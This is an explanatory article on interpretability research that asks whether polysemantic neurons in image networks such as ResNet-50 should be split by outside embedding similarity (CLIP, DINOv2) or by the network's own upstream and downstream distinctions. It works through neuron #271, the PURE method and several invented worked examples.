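# Splitting a polysemantic neuron: by how its images look, or by the distinctions the network itself uses

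## A neuron with several meanings, and the case that raised the question

An image-recognition network passes the pixels of a picture through a series of layers to produce a label, such as "beagle" or "sports car". Each layer consists of many units called neurons, and each neuron outputs a number, its activation, for a given picture. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, want to know what makes each neuron's activation high. Some neurons respond strongly to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout, and are called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons respond strongly to two or more kinds of picture that appear unrelated.

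Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to explain, so researchers have developed methods for splitting them. A split usually divides the pictures that excite a neuron most into parts, in the hope that each part corresponds to one meaning. (Some methods divide the neuron's incoming weights instead.) It is not obvious what makes a split correct. The test could be whether the pictures within a part resemble each other, or whether the parts match a distinction that the network itself makes. The two tests will probably give the same result for a neuron that responds to lipstick and to wild boar, but they seem to give different results for at least one neuron in a widely used network, which is the case that raised the question.

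### Neurons and their top-activating sets

A neuron multiplies each activation in the layer before it by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. In most image networks, a negative total becomes zero. In a convolutional network, the same weights slide across the whole picture and produce a grid of activations, one for each position, called a channel. Researchers who work on image networks often write "neuron" when they mean the whole channel, and they take the highest value in the grid as its response to the picture. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, has 2,048 such neurons in its penultimate layer. The smaller ResNet-34 has 512.

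To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large collection of pictures through the network and look at the 50 or 100 that activate the neuron most, called its top-activating set. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) introduced one of the splitting methods in *PURE*. For each neuron, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most from the test set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. Whole photographs can mislead, because a neuron may respond to only a small patch. One of their neurons, for example, responds to vegetation on the horizon, whether or not the photograph also contains a boat or an airplane. They therefore estimated which pixels had contributed to the activation and cropped each picture to that region.

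Even with cropping, the ranking shows only the strongest responses, so if one kind of picture excites the neuron much more than another, the other kind may never reach the top 100.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an example that introductions to the subject still use. A neuron in InceptionV1, an older image network, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To test whether these share a property too subtle for people to notice, one can generate an artificial image by adjusting its pixels until the neuron responds strongly. Images made this way showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* gives "sleekness" as a made-up example of a shared property. If the neuron responded to sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but in experiments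 on neurons of this kind, only the cats and cars produced a response.

A neuron can have varied top-activating images without being polysemantic. Some neurons in InceptionV1, for example, respond to dog heads in any pose. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads along separate pathways and then combines them. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron multifaceted because it responds to several different cases, which here are related. They call a neuron polysemantic in the special case where the things that excite it are unrelated. The classification therefore depends on who or what decides whether two pictures are related.

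### Why one neuron ends up with several meanings

The usual explanation is superposition. A network has use for many more features (roughly, properties of the input that it represents) than it has neurons. Features are also sparse, meaning that most are absent from most pictures, so a layer can store each feature as a pattern across several neurons and let the patterns overlap. Each neuron then takes part in several patterns and responds to several things. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look faintly active. Olah and colleagues traced a case of superposition in InceptionV1. One layer contains a clean car detector, which responds to wheels below and windows above. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still recover which of the two was present, as long as cars and dogs rarely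 appear in the same picture.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the arithmetic with colours. Suppose a system has only two numbers in which to store amounts of red, green and blue. It can assign red to the point (1, 0), green to (−1/2, √3/2) and blue to (−1/2, −√3/2), three directions spread evenly around a circle, and store any mixture as their sum, weighted by the amounts r, g and b of the three colours. The two stored numbers are then

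$$\left(r-\frac{g+b}{2},\ \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,(g-b)\right).$$

The first number now depends on all three colours and the second on two of them, so neither has a single meaning. Different mixtures can also give the same two numbers. A dark red with r = 1/3 and g = b = 0 gives (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon with r = 1 and g = b = 2/3. But if at most two of the colours are ever present at once, the two numbers determine the mixture exactly.

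Small networks, at least, learn such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it stored only the two most important. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They add that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

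Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity that researchers observe. An Alignment Forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists other possible causes. For instance, a network might have no more features than neurons and still store them along directions that do not line up with individual neurons.

The term "feature" has no settled definition either. Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first, any function of the input, would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, a property that people understand, would leave out properties that nobody understands yet, which a network may well use. The third, which they adopt as a working definition, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. The goal of splitting a neuron into parts with one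 feature each is therefore vague too.

### How a split is made

Most splitting methods take the neuron's top-activating set, represent each picture in it by a vector (a list of numbers), and cluster the vectors so that pictures with similar vectors end up in the same part. A common clustering method is k-means, which places centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The user has to choose the number of centres, and therefore parts, beforehand. K-means with two centres will return two parts whether the neuron has one meaning or three. Dreyer and colleagues show examples of neurons with three meanings that two parts do not separate well.

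The second step is decisive because the clustering uses only the pictures' vectors. Those vectors can come from inside or outside the network.

One way to compare pictures from inside the network is by attribution, which scores how much each earlier unit contributed to the neuron's activation on a given picture. A simple version multiplies the earlier unit's activation by the rate at which the neuron's activation changes with it. Doing this for every unit in the preceding layer gives a vector of upstream contributions. Two pictures have similar vectors if the same earlier units drive the neuron for both, regardless of how the pictures look to a person. PURE relies on attributions.

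An outside vector comes from an embedding model, a separately trained network that turns any picture into a vector (its embedding) so that similar pictures lie close together. Which pictures count as similar depends on the training. OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with captions, pulling each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Meta trained DINOv2 on images alone. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) present it in *DINOv2* as a source of general-purpose visual features.

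Some evidence suggests that CLIP sorts pictures by what they show and DINOv2 by how they look. In *Data or Language Supervision* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP and the original DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, with the same architecture on the same ten million images. They then searched for pairs of images that one model placed close together and the other far apart. CLIP tended to group pictures by the type of object and by any text in them, while DINO tended to group them by colour and style. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) uses DINOv2 as its reference for visual difference when searching for pairs that look clearly different but that CLIP encodes almost identically.

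But neither model measures only appearance, and which aspect of a picture dominates seems to depend on the pictures being compared. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) finds that, on photographs of dog breeds, CLIP's clusters follow the dog's posture and DINOv2's follow the breed. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) likewise describes DINOv2 as strong on distinctions between categories and weak on many of the attributes that captions mention.

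### Neuron #271

Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to evaluate their splits of neurons in ResNet networks. A split scored well if cropped images from the same part lay close together in CLIP's embedding and images from different parts lay far apart. In their limitations section, they state that they assumed the embeddings of foundation models (large general-purpose models such as CLIP and DINOv2) to be "ideal indicators for human interpretability and disentanglement". They also write that tests in controlled settings or with human feedback would be valuable.

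The appendix lists some ResNet-50 neurons that challenge the assumption, because clustering their images by the network's attributions gives different results from clustering them by CLIP. The clearest case is neuron #271. Its top-activating images include toy windmills and dogs, and it seems to respond to a triangular shape found in both the windmills and the dogs' ears. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, but their attributions are close together, so largely the same units in the preceding layer drive the neuron in both cases.

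Two other neurons show a similar pattern. Neuron #1032 seems to respond to lines that radiate outwards, and CLIP puts the dog pictures from its set in a separate cluster. CLIP does the same with the monkey pictures from neuron #1121's set. Dreyer and colleagues don't name what this neuron's pictures have in common, and they count it among the neurons whose meaning is abstract and hard to understand.

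If the triangle reading is right, #271 has only one meaning, which covers objects that people call by different names, so the neuron should not be split. But a score based on CLIP would be higher for a method that separated dogs from windmills than for one that left them together. Dreyer and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and call it a disadvantage of using CLIP for evaluation.

The triangle interpretation comes from looking at the pictures, and they hedge it with "seems". They report no test of the kind that ruled out a shared property in the cat-and-car neuron, such as generating images that excite #271, or showing it sails and road signs to see whether other triangles excite it too. Such a test would help because people are good at finding a common shape in any handful of pictures. The closeness of the attributions is evidence that doesn't depend on visual judgment, but it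 shows only that similar units are involved, not that those units detect triangles.

Not every disagreement in the appendix counts against CLIP. For neurons #614 and #1055, the attributions of pictures from a single ImageNet class, lacewings in one case and buckeyes in the other, lie so close together that they distort the clustering. In these cases the network's own vectors follow the object class too closely, so the difference is not simply that CLIP sorts by category and the network by shape.

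The discussion of these neurons ends with the question of whether a split should separate clusters "according to visual difference or semantic difference (as seen by the model)". Here "visual difference" means what CLIP measures, and "semantic difference" means what the network distinguishes. The terms are easy to misread because on neuron #271, CLIP sorts images by object category, such as dogs and windmills, which most people would call a semantic distinction. The neuron itself responds to a triangle, which is a visual property.

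The two words cover three separate matters: how things look, what people call them, and what the network uses. Things can also look alike in one respect and not in another, as a windmill and a dog's ear may share an outline but differ in colour and texture. In the cat-and-car neuron, cats and car fronts look different and have different names, and evidence from InceptionV1 suggests that the network stores them as different features, so nearly any standard would give the same split. In neuron #271, the outlines match, the names differ, and the network appears to make no distinction, so no split can satisfy all three standards.

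## What could make a split correct: definitions and arguments

The standards that a split might have to meet are easier to compare when each is stated as a condition on a partition of the top-activating set. A partition puts each picture in exactly one part. A partition with a single part leaves the neuron whole.

### Four criteria

Four conditions cover most of what researchers seem to have in mind.

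- Under the outside-similarity criterion, a split is correct if an outside embedding model places pictures from the same part close together and pictures from different parts far apart.
- Under the upstream criterion, a split is correct if the same units in earlier layers drive the neuron for every picture in a part, and different units drive it for different parts.
- Under the downstream criterion, a split is correct if later layers use the neuron's activation in the same way for every picture in a part, and in different ways for different parts.
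- Under the shared-meaning criterion, a split is correct if people see one common meaning in each part and no common meaning across parts.

The outside-similarity, upstream and downstream criteria have the same mathematical form. Each assigns a vector $v_i$ to picture $i$, and a split does well if the gap

$$G=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{different parts}}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert-\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{same part}}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert$$

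is large, where both means run over pairs of different pictures. For the outside-similarity criterion, $v_i$ is the picture's embedding. With CLIP embeddings, $G$ is the quantity that Dreyer and colleagues used to rank neurons from monosemantic to polysemantic. For the upstream criterion, $v_i$ lists the contributions of the earlier units. If $a_u$ is the activation of unit $u$ and $A$ is the activation of the neuron, the entry for $u$ is $a_u\,\partial A/\partial a_u$. For the downstream criterion, $v_i$ can list how fast each later unit, or each output of the network, changes as the neuron's activation rises.

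A positive gap is not enough to justify a split, because clustering will produce one for almost any set of pictures. Dividing the pictures into two groups brought those within each group closer together in CLIP's embedding for most of the 2,048 ResNet-50 neurons, but the improvement was large for only a few hundred. Each criterion therefore needs a threshold below which the neuron stays whole, and the definitions do not include one.

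### Related and unrelated meanings

The shared-meaning criterion is the closest of the four to the usual definition of polysemanticity, but it has no formula. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty for language models. One can cluster the texts that excite a neuron most. Several clear clusters suggest several meanings, but a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons could also produce several clusters. Gurnee and colleagues call such a neuron faceted, because its clusters share a meaning, and call a neuron polysemantic if its clusters do not, as with dice and poetry. They say the distinction is subjective for now, because nobody has defined what it means for two clusters to share a meaning, and they leave a formal definition to future work.

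One problem with requiring a common meaning is that almost any two things share some description. A knife and a lipstick are both small objects that people hold, and dice and poetry are both human inventions. The criterion therefore needs a limit on how general the common meaning may be, and people will set that limit differently. Cutlery is an easy case because English has a word for it. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, so a Russian speaker and an English speaker might disagree about whether a neuron that responds to both has one meaning.

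The meaning people see in a neuron also depends on which examples they look at. Gurnee and colleagues found several neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in one particular sport. When they averaged each neuron's activation over every occurrence of each word, most of these neurons responded to anything connected with the sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

### A worked example

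An invented example shows how the criteria can disagree. Suppose a neuron takes input from four units in the preceding layer, which respond to triangles, fur, windmill vanes and text. Its weights on them are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, respectively, and its bias is zero. Three pictures activate it equally.

| Picture | Upstream activations (triangle, fur, vanes, text) | Contributions | Neuron's activation |
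|---|---|---|---|
| Dog ear | (4, 2, 0, 0) | (4, 0.4, 0, 0) | 4.4 |
| Windmill | (4, 0, 2, 0) | (4, 0, 0.4, 0) | 4.4 |
| Sign | (0, 0, 0, 4.4) | (0, 0, 0, 4.4) | 4.4 |

Each contribution is the unit's activation times its weight. A standard way to compare two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. For the ear and the windmill it is

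$$\frac{4\times 4}{4^2+0.4^2}=\frac{16}{16.16}\approx 0.99.$$

The cosine between the sign and either of the others is 0, so the upstream criterion puts the ear and the windmill together and the sign in a part of its own. Comparing the upstream activations directly would separate the ear from the windmill more, with a cosine of 0.8, because the activations include fur and vanes at full strength even though both barely affect this neuron.

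Now suppose that an outside embedding model gives the windmill and the sign a similarity of 0.8, because both are man-made objects, and gives the ear a similarity of 0.3 with the windmill and 0.2 with the sign. These figures are also invented. Under the outside-similarity criterion, the windmill belongs with the sign, and the ear stands alone. A researcher who used this model to compare two splitting methods would prefer the one that separated the ear from the windmill, even though the same triangle unit supplies nine tenths of the neuron's activation for both images.

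People could defend either split. "Triangular things" fits the ear and the windmill, and "man-made things" fits the windmill and the sign.

### One number for every cause

The neuron's output is 4.4 for all three pictures. A later unit that reads the neuron receives 4.4 times a fixed weight, and this product carries no trace of whether an ear, a windmill or a sign caused it. If later layers treat the three pictures differently, they must do so with the help of other neurons. (A convolutional channel passes on one number per position, so later layers also receive the location of the cause, but still not its kind.)

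Gurnee and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary language model in which each of 100 neurons represents both a feature of Python code and a feature of romance novels. No text is both, so the model can separately compute which kind of text the input is and use that to determine which feature each activation represents. The neurons can then keep representing two features each without causing confusion.

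A later unit's output is a function $F(a, u)$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation and $u$ is everything else that reaches the later unit. If two pictures produce the same $a$, a small change in $a$ can affect the output differently only if $u$ differs between them. A split under the downstream criterion therefore depends partly on the neuron's surroundings.

Suppose the neuron in the example shares its layer with a fur detector, whose output is 2 for the ear and 0 for the other two pictures. A dog unit in the next layer adds the two outputs, subtracts 5, and outputs zero if the result is negative. For the ear, the result is 4.4 + 2 − 5 = 1.4, so any small rise in the neuron's activation raises the dog unit's output by the same amount. For the windmill and the sign, the result is −0.6, so the unit outputs zero and a small rise has no effect. For this unit, the downstream criterion separates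 the ear from the windmill and the sign, which is the opposite of the upstream result and happens to match the invented outside model.

"The distinctions that the network itself makes" can mean two things. The upstream criterion concerns differences in what causes the neuron to activate, which can't be seen in its output. The downstream criterion concerns differences in how the network uses that output, which depend on other neurons. Researchers have reason to prefer the upstream criterion if they want to know what the neuron detects, and the downstream one if they want to know what it does for the network.

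### The last block of ResNet-50

The downstream criterion gives a definite answer in the layer that Dreyer and colleagues studied. According to *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet family, the last block of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 channels, each a 7 by 7 grid of activations. The network averages each grid and passes the 2,048 averages to one linear layer, which outputs 1,000 scores, called logits, one for each ImageNet class. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

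Let $\bar A_k$ be the average activation of channel $k$. The logit for class $c$ is

$$z_c=b_c+\sum_{k=1}^{2048}W_{ck}\,\bar A_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial \bar A_k}=W_{ck}.$$

The weight $W_{ck}$ became fixed when training ended and does not depend on the picture. Raising the neuron's average activation by one unit adds the same amount to the "beagle" logit whether the picture shows a dog, a windmill or a lipstick. The vectors $v_i$ of the downstream criterion are then identical for all pictures, the gap $G$ is zero for every partition, and the neuron should stay whole. (Researchers rank pictures by the highest value in the grid, while the network uses the average, so two pictures with equal peaks can shift the logits by different amounts. But the shifts across the thousand classes always have the same proportions.)

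This result holds not only for #271, where leaving the neuron whole seems right, but for every neuron in the layer, including the one that responds to lipstick and wild boar. The network can still tell lipstick from boars, because the linear layer adds up all 2,048 neurons, including those that respond to only one of the two.

An experiment by Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, indicates that a network can spread the evidence for a class across many neurons. They treated a ResNet-50 as a feature extractor followed by a linear decision layer. When they let each class use only the ten neurons with the largest weights, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74 to 58 percent. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 55 percent. Neither group matched the full network, so there is little reason to expect each neuron to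 have an unambiguous meaning by itself.

One could avoid the result by measuring effects on the probabilities instead of the logits. If $P_c$ is the probability of class $c$, then

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial \bar A_k}=P_c\Big(W_{ck}-\sum_j P_jW_{jk}\Big),$$

which does vary from picture to picture. But it varies only through the probabilities, that is, through which classes the network already favours and how strongly. The dogs and windmills of #271 would probably come apart on this measure because the network favours different classes for them, even if the neuron detects the same triangle in both. The downstream criterion is more informative in earlier layers, where later units can combine the neuron with others before a nonlinear step, as the dog unit did.

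### A neuron with two causes and one meaning

The upstream criterion avoids this problem but has trouble with other neurons, such as the dog-head detectors in InceptionV1, which combine separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. According to Olah and colleagues, the pathways run side by side for three layers and inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast. Olah and colleagues call the final combination "unioning over cases".

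If these pathways were the only routes to the detector, left-facing and right-facing heads would have contribution vectors with a cosine near 0, like the ear and the sign in the worked example. The correct split under the upstream criterion would then have two parts. Yet most people would say the neuron has one meaning, "dog head", and Olah and colleagues do not count it as polysemantic.

They also mention more direct routes, in which parts of a head influence the detector without passing through either pathway. How much these routes change the result depends on their strength. Suppose one shared unit supplies a quarter of the activation and a unit specific to each pose supplies the rest. The contributions for the two poses are then proportional to (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), with a cosine of 0.1. If the shares are reversed, the cosine is 0.9, so a neuron with the same meaning could fall on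 either side of a threshold.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a concept as a unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. It adds that a concept's identity depends on what the information means, not on the process that recognises it. This definition rules out a purely upstream criterion, because two pathways that detect the same thing would be one concept.

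A defender of the upstream criterion could answer that the left-right split still describes the network accurately. The network could have detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced the more elaborate circuit. An explanation of how the detector works should include both pathways. This seems right, but it makes the upstream criterion a test for separate causes, and we still need another standard to decide whether separate causes are separate meanings.

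The upstream criterion can also make the opposite error and leave a polysemantic neuron whole. If a unit in the preceding layer responds to both cats and cars, a neuron that reads only this unit will have identical contributions for both, so the criterion won't split it. Superposition makes such units likely, and they might be why #271's attributions for dogs and windmills are so close. Tracing the contributions further back would help, but unrelated pictures are more likely to share units in earlier layers, since all pictures enter the network through the same input pixels.

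### The case for an outside judge

Given these problems, there are good reasons to have someone or something outside the network decide whether a split is correct. The most basic is that explanations are for people. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise. If nobody can say what the inputs in each part of a split have in common, splitting the neuron has left several things to explain instead of one.

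A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a related point. Knowing the weights of a classifier that separates A from B is not enough to tell whether it is safe. One also has to know what A and B are, because the same weights could be harmless on one set of inputs and dangerous on another. Similarly, to explain the parts of a neuron, someone has to look at the images as well as list the upstream units that drive each part.

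Someone who favours the network's own distinctions can agree with all of this and still object to letting people decide how to split the neuron. The network's computation could determine the parts, and people could then describe them. If they can't describe a part, the split may still be correct, and they would have a reason to look at more images.

Another argument for scoring splits with CLIP is its independence. If a method clusters contribution vectors and a researcher then scores it by how close those same vectors are, it will do well more or less by construction. CLIP has no part in computing the contributions, so agreement with CLIP gives us new information. Dreyer and colleagues present it as a "quantitative and objective measure" of monosemanticity. But a researcher can also get independence without an outside model, for instance by splitting a neuron according to its upstream causes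 and testing the split on its downstream effects, or on pictures that were not used in the clustering. An independent measure may also measure something else. In the worked example, the invented outside model is entirely independent of the network, and it favours the split that the contributions contradict.

An outside model also makes results comparable across networks. CLIP places pictures in the same space whichever network they excite, so distances for ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 share a scale. Contribution vectors from two networks don't, because they list different units. Effects on the logits of the same thousand classes would be comparable to some degree, but in the last block, as shown above, they cannot distinguish one split from another. A common scale seems to be a real advantage, though it is useful only if it measures the right thing.

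All these arguments support using human judgments more strongly than they support using CLIP, which is at best a substitute for them. Experiments can settle whether a particular automatic measure agrees with people. For example, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes an automatic measure of how interpretable a neuron is and validates it against a large database of human judgments.

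### The case for the network's own distinctions

The main argument on the other side starts from a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to keep in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

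Jacovi and Goldberg write about explanations of a language model's decisions, but a split also explains why a neuron responds as it does. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve people's opinions of an explanation's quality. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, they reject tests that compare an explanation with correct answers supplied by people, since those answers reflect what the model should do. By this reasoning, the shared-meaning criterion measures plausibility. The outside-similarity criterion probably does too, at least with CLIP, since CLIP's similarities were shaped by captions, which record how people describe pictures.

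Even an explanation that helps its users may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations, reject the others, and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

But people can help test faithfulness by predicting what the network will do instead of rating an explanation. Wong and colleagues ran such a test. Besides the usual decision layer, they trained a sparse one that used only a few neurons for each class. They showed participants visualisations of five neurons that one of these layers used for a class, with their weights, and asked which of three pictures the model would give the highest probability for that class. Participants did not know what the class was, so they could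 not rely on their own knowledge of it. They chose correctly 63 percent of the time for the sparse layer and 36 percent for the usual one, compared with 33 percent for guessing. A similar test for splits would show people a neuron's parts and ask them to predict which new pictures will excite the neuron or what a change to the network will do.

Prediction provides a separate argument for the upstream split. Olah and colleagues hold that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. In the worked example, setting the triangle weight to zero would reduce the neuron's activation from 4.4 to 0.4 for both the ear and the windmill, and leave it at 4.4 for the sign. One would expect this result from the upstream split, but not from the split that groups the windmill with the sign.

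Networks also learn features that people would not think of. InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, low-detail texture on the other. Olah and colleagues call them high-low frequency detectors and think they help the network find the edges of objects in front of blurred backgrounds. They had not expected such a feature and at first found the neurons confusing. In a language model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responds to passive verbs, to prepositions and similar words next to those verbs, and to past participles in certain clauses. Someone who sorted its examples by ordinary grammatical categories might well split it into three. Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's features match categories familiar to people.

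The high-low frequency detectors can also be used to defend the shared-meaning criterion. Olah and colleagues found the detectors simple once they understood them, and most readers can follow the description. So people can learn a new category and then apply it, and the criterion can allow for this if the judges have time to study the neuron. An embedding model can't learn the category this way, because its similarities were fixed before anyone asked about the neuron.

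*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes the strongest case for using the network's own distinctions. It contrasts features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in a layer's activations, with features of the model, which the model's computations use. The two can differ because activations inherit patterns from the data. Suppose every input to a network is a pair of numbers that lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. A researcher who studies the activations may find the curve and mistakenly conclude that the network has learned it.

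Another of its examples concerns blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, in a network whose later layers use colour and shape separately. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large learned set. With four features to assign, it would learn one for each combination, since one feature per picture is sparser than two. These features would be clear and easy to name, but they would not be the ones the later layers use. The activations alone don't show which description is right. That depends on how later layers use them, so the example supports the downstream criterion more than the upstream one. It also means that a split into neat clusters of pictures, or even of the network's own activations, may have no role in the network's computation.

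One commenter replied that this kind of mismatch does little harm. The model represents things in its own way and researchers have to translate that into human terms, so a description by combinations loses nothing essential. The effect of "red" on later layers can be recovered from the effects of "red square" and "red circle". The Apollo researchers answered that the same argument would make a list of neuron activations an explanation, which nobody considers it to be, because the neurons also contain all the right information, divided differently. They said the whole task is to find the right division. The commenter accepted the point about neurons but thought that knowing which human concepts a model represents, even without knowing their exact structure, is very different from not knowing the concepts at all.

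Which side is right seems to depend on what the split is for. A split in human terms may be good enough for finding out whether a network represents dogs at all, but it probably isn't good enough for predicting what will happen when someone edits the network.

However, nobody can observe the network's own distinctions directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers measure faithfulness through substitutes that rest on different assumptions, so their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. It treats validating these measures as an open problem. The upstream and downstream criteria are two such substitutes, and they can give different answers for the same invented neuron with four inputs.

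Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness. With the upstream criterion, this is easy to do for a split by calculating the share of the variation in the contribution vectors (measured as squared distance from the average) that lies between the parts. In the worked example, grouping the ear with the windmill accounts for 99 percent of the variation, and grouping the windmill with the sign accounts for 25 percent.

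## Evidence from the network's own connections: splitting by what drives the neuron

The upstream criterion requires comparing pictures by what made the neuron respond. Researchers first clustered pictures by everything a layer detects in them, then narrowed the comparison to the units that drive one neuron, and later used the clusters to rewire the network. At each stage they also needed a score to show that the split was good. Several of these scores are hard to interpret because they measure similarity in the same space as the clustering, or in one close to it.

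### Clustering a layer's activations

The simplest way to split a neuron without an outside model is to cluster pictures by their activation vectors, which list the activation of every neuron in a layer. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues did this for Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023). They chose a late layer with 2,048 channels and averaged each channel over the picture. They searched a sample of ImageNet with 130 pictures per class for the 100 pictures that most excited a given neuron.

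O'Mahony and colleagues start with each picture in its own cluster and merge the closest clusters until the remaining ones are further apart than a distance set by the user. They then use K-means to divide the pictures again into the same number of clusters, which makes it easy to drop pictures far from their cluster's centre. After also discarding clusters of fewer than five pictures, they average the vectors in each remaining cluster and scale the result to length 1. This "concept vector" is a direction in the layer's activation space that represents one part of the neuron.

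Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and three further pictures showed net-like patterns. The method separated the apples from the sports and discarded the nets. The final split covers only 52 of the 100 top-activating pictures. The method did not split neuron 16, which responded to elliptical shapes in many categories of object. That is the result one would want for a shape detector, which #271 may be. Neuron 1 responded to underwater pictures. At one distance setting it had two parts, scuba divers and general underwater scenes such as coral, and at a larger setting it had one. O'Mahony and colleagues present this as an advantage, because users can choose how fine the parts should be, and they suggest that concepts may vary continuously. If concepts do vary continuously, neuron 1 may not have a single correct number of parts.

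The method uses the network's own vectors, but it does not apply the upstream criterion, because the neuron's incoming weights play no part in the clustering. The neuron's activations determine which 100 pictures are clustered, and after that the neuron is just one of the 2,048 entries in each picture's vector. Two neurons with the same top-activating pictures would therefore get the same split even if they detected different things in them. The clustering compares what the rest of the layer detects, which is closer to the information that later layers could use to tell the neuron's causes apart.

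O'Mahony and colleagues chose Euclidean distance because earlier work had found it highly predictive of which images people perceive as similar. So they trusted distances inside the network partly because those distances track how similar images look to people.

Some of their checks were almost certain to succeed. They found that the pictures in a cluster line up much better with the cluster's concept vector than with the neuron's own direction. But the concept vector is the average of the cluster's vectors, so no vector of the same length can have a larger average projection. They also found larger distances between the apple and sports pictures than within either group, but they measured those distances in the same space they had used to cluster the pictures. Their small study with human participants, described in "Evidence from people", doesn't have this problem.

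### Clustering contributions

Dreyer and colleagues used contributions instead of activations. They assumed that each single-meaning feature has its own circuit (the subset of earlier units and connections that computes it), and that a neuron becomes polysemantic when several circuits share it. If so, pictures with different meanings should excite the neuron through different earlier units.

To find those units, they started from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes an activation backwards through the network. Each unit receives relevance in proportion to what it added. If unit $i$ adds $z_{ij}$ to the total $z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}$ of a later unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$, it receives

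$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

They mostly used a simple variant, the unit's activation times the gradient, which gives the same contributions as in the worked example above when the units feed the neuron directly. They went back only one layer and left clustering full circuits to future work.

PURE computes this vector for each of the 100 pictures that activate the neuron most strongly, then clusters the vectors with k-means. Each cluster centre becomes a "virtual neuron", though the network itself does not change. For a new picture, PURE computes the contributions and treats the virtual neuron with the nearest centre as the active one.

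Contributions clearly work better than activations for the neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Its images also contain boats and airplanes, which change the layer's activations a good deal but have little effect on this neuron, so the contributions stay similar. For other neurons, PURE separated printed letters from orcas (#1381) and badgers from the ketchup and mustard in hot dogs (#915).

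Dreyer and colleagues compared three ways of splitting each neuron's 100 pictures: by contributions, by the layer's activations (as O'Mahony and colleagues had proposed), and by DINOv2 embeddings. They scored each split by the CLIP distances within and between its clusters. Contributions gave better separated clusters than activations and came close to DINOv2. This held for ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 and for two to five clusters. With more clusters, the distance within clusters fell, but the distance between them often fell too, which Dreyer and colleagues take as a sign that most of the neurons have only one meaning.

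A second experiment compared distances directly, without clustering. For pairs among the 50 pictures that excited each neuron most, CLIP distance correlated more strongly with the distance between the pictures' contributions than with the distance between their activations.

The number of neurons counted as polysemantic depends on the method. The count of a few hundred out of 2,048 in ResNet-50 comes from clustering CLIP embeddings, so it is based on an outside model's measure of image similarity. When Dreyer and colleagues drew five neurons at random and clustered their contributions, they judged three to be polysemantic. Five neurons are too few to contradict the count from all 2,048, but O'Mahony and colleagues also found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed in a different network.

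### What agreement with CLIP shows

The CLIP scores do show that the contributions contain information about what the pictures depict, because clustering by noise would have produced no gap in CLIP distance.

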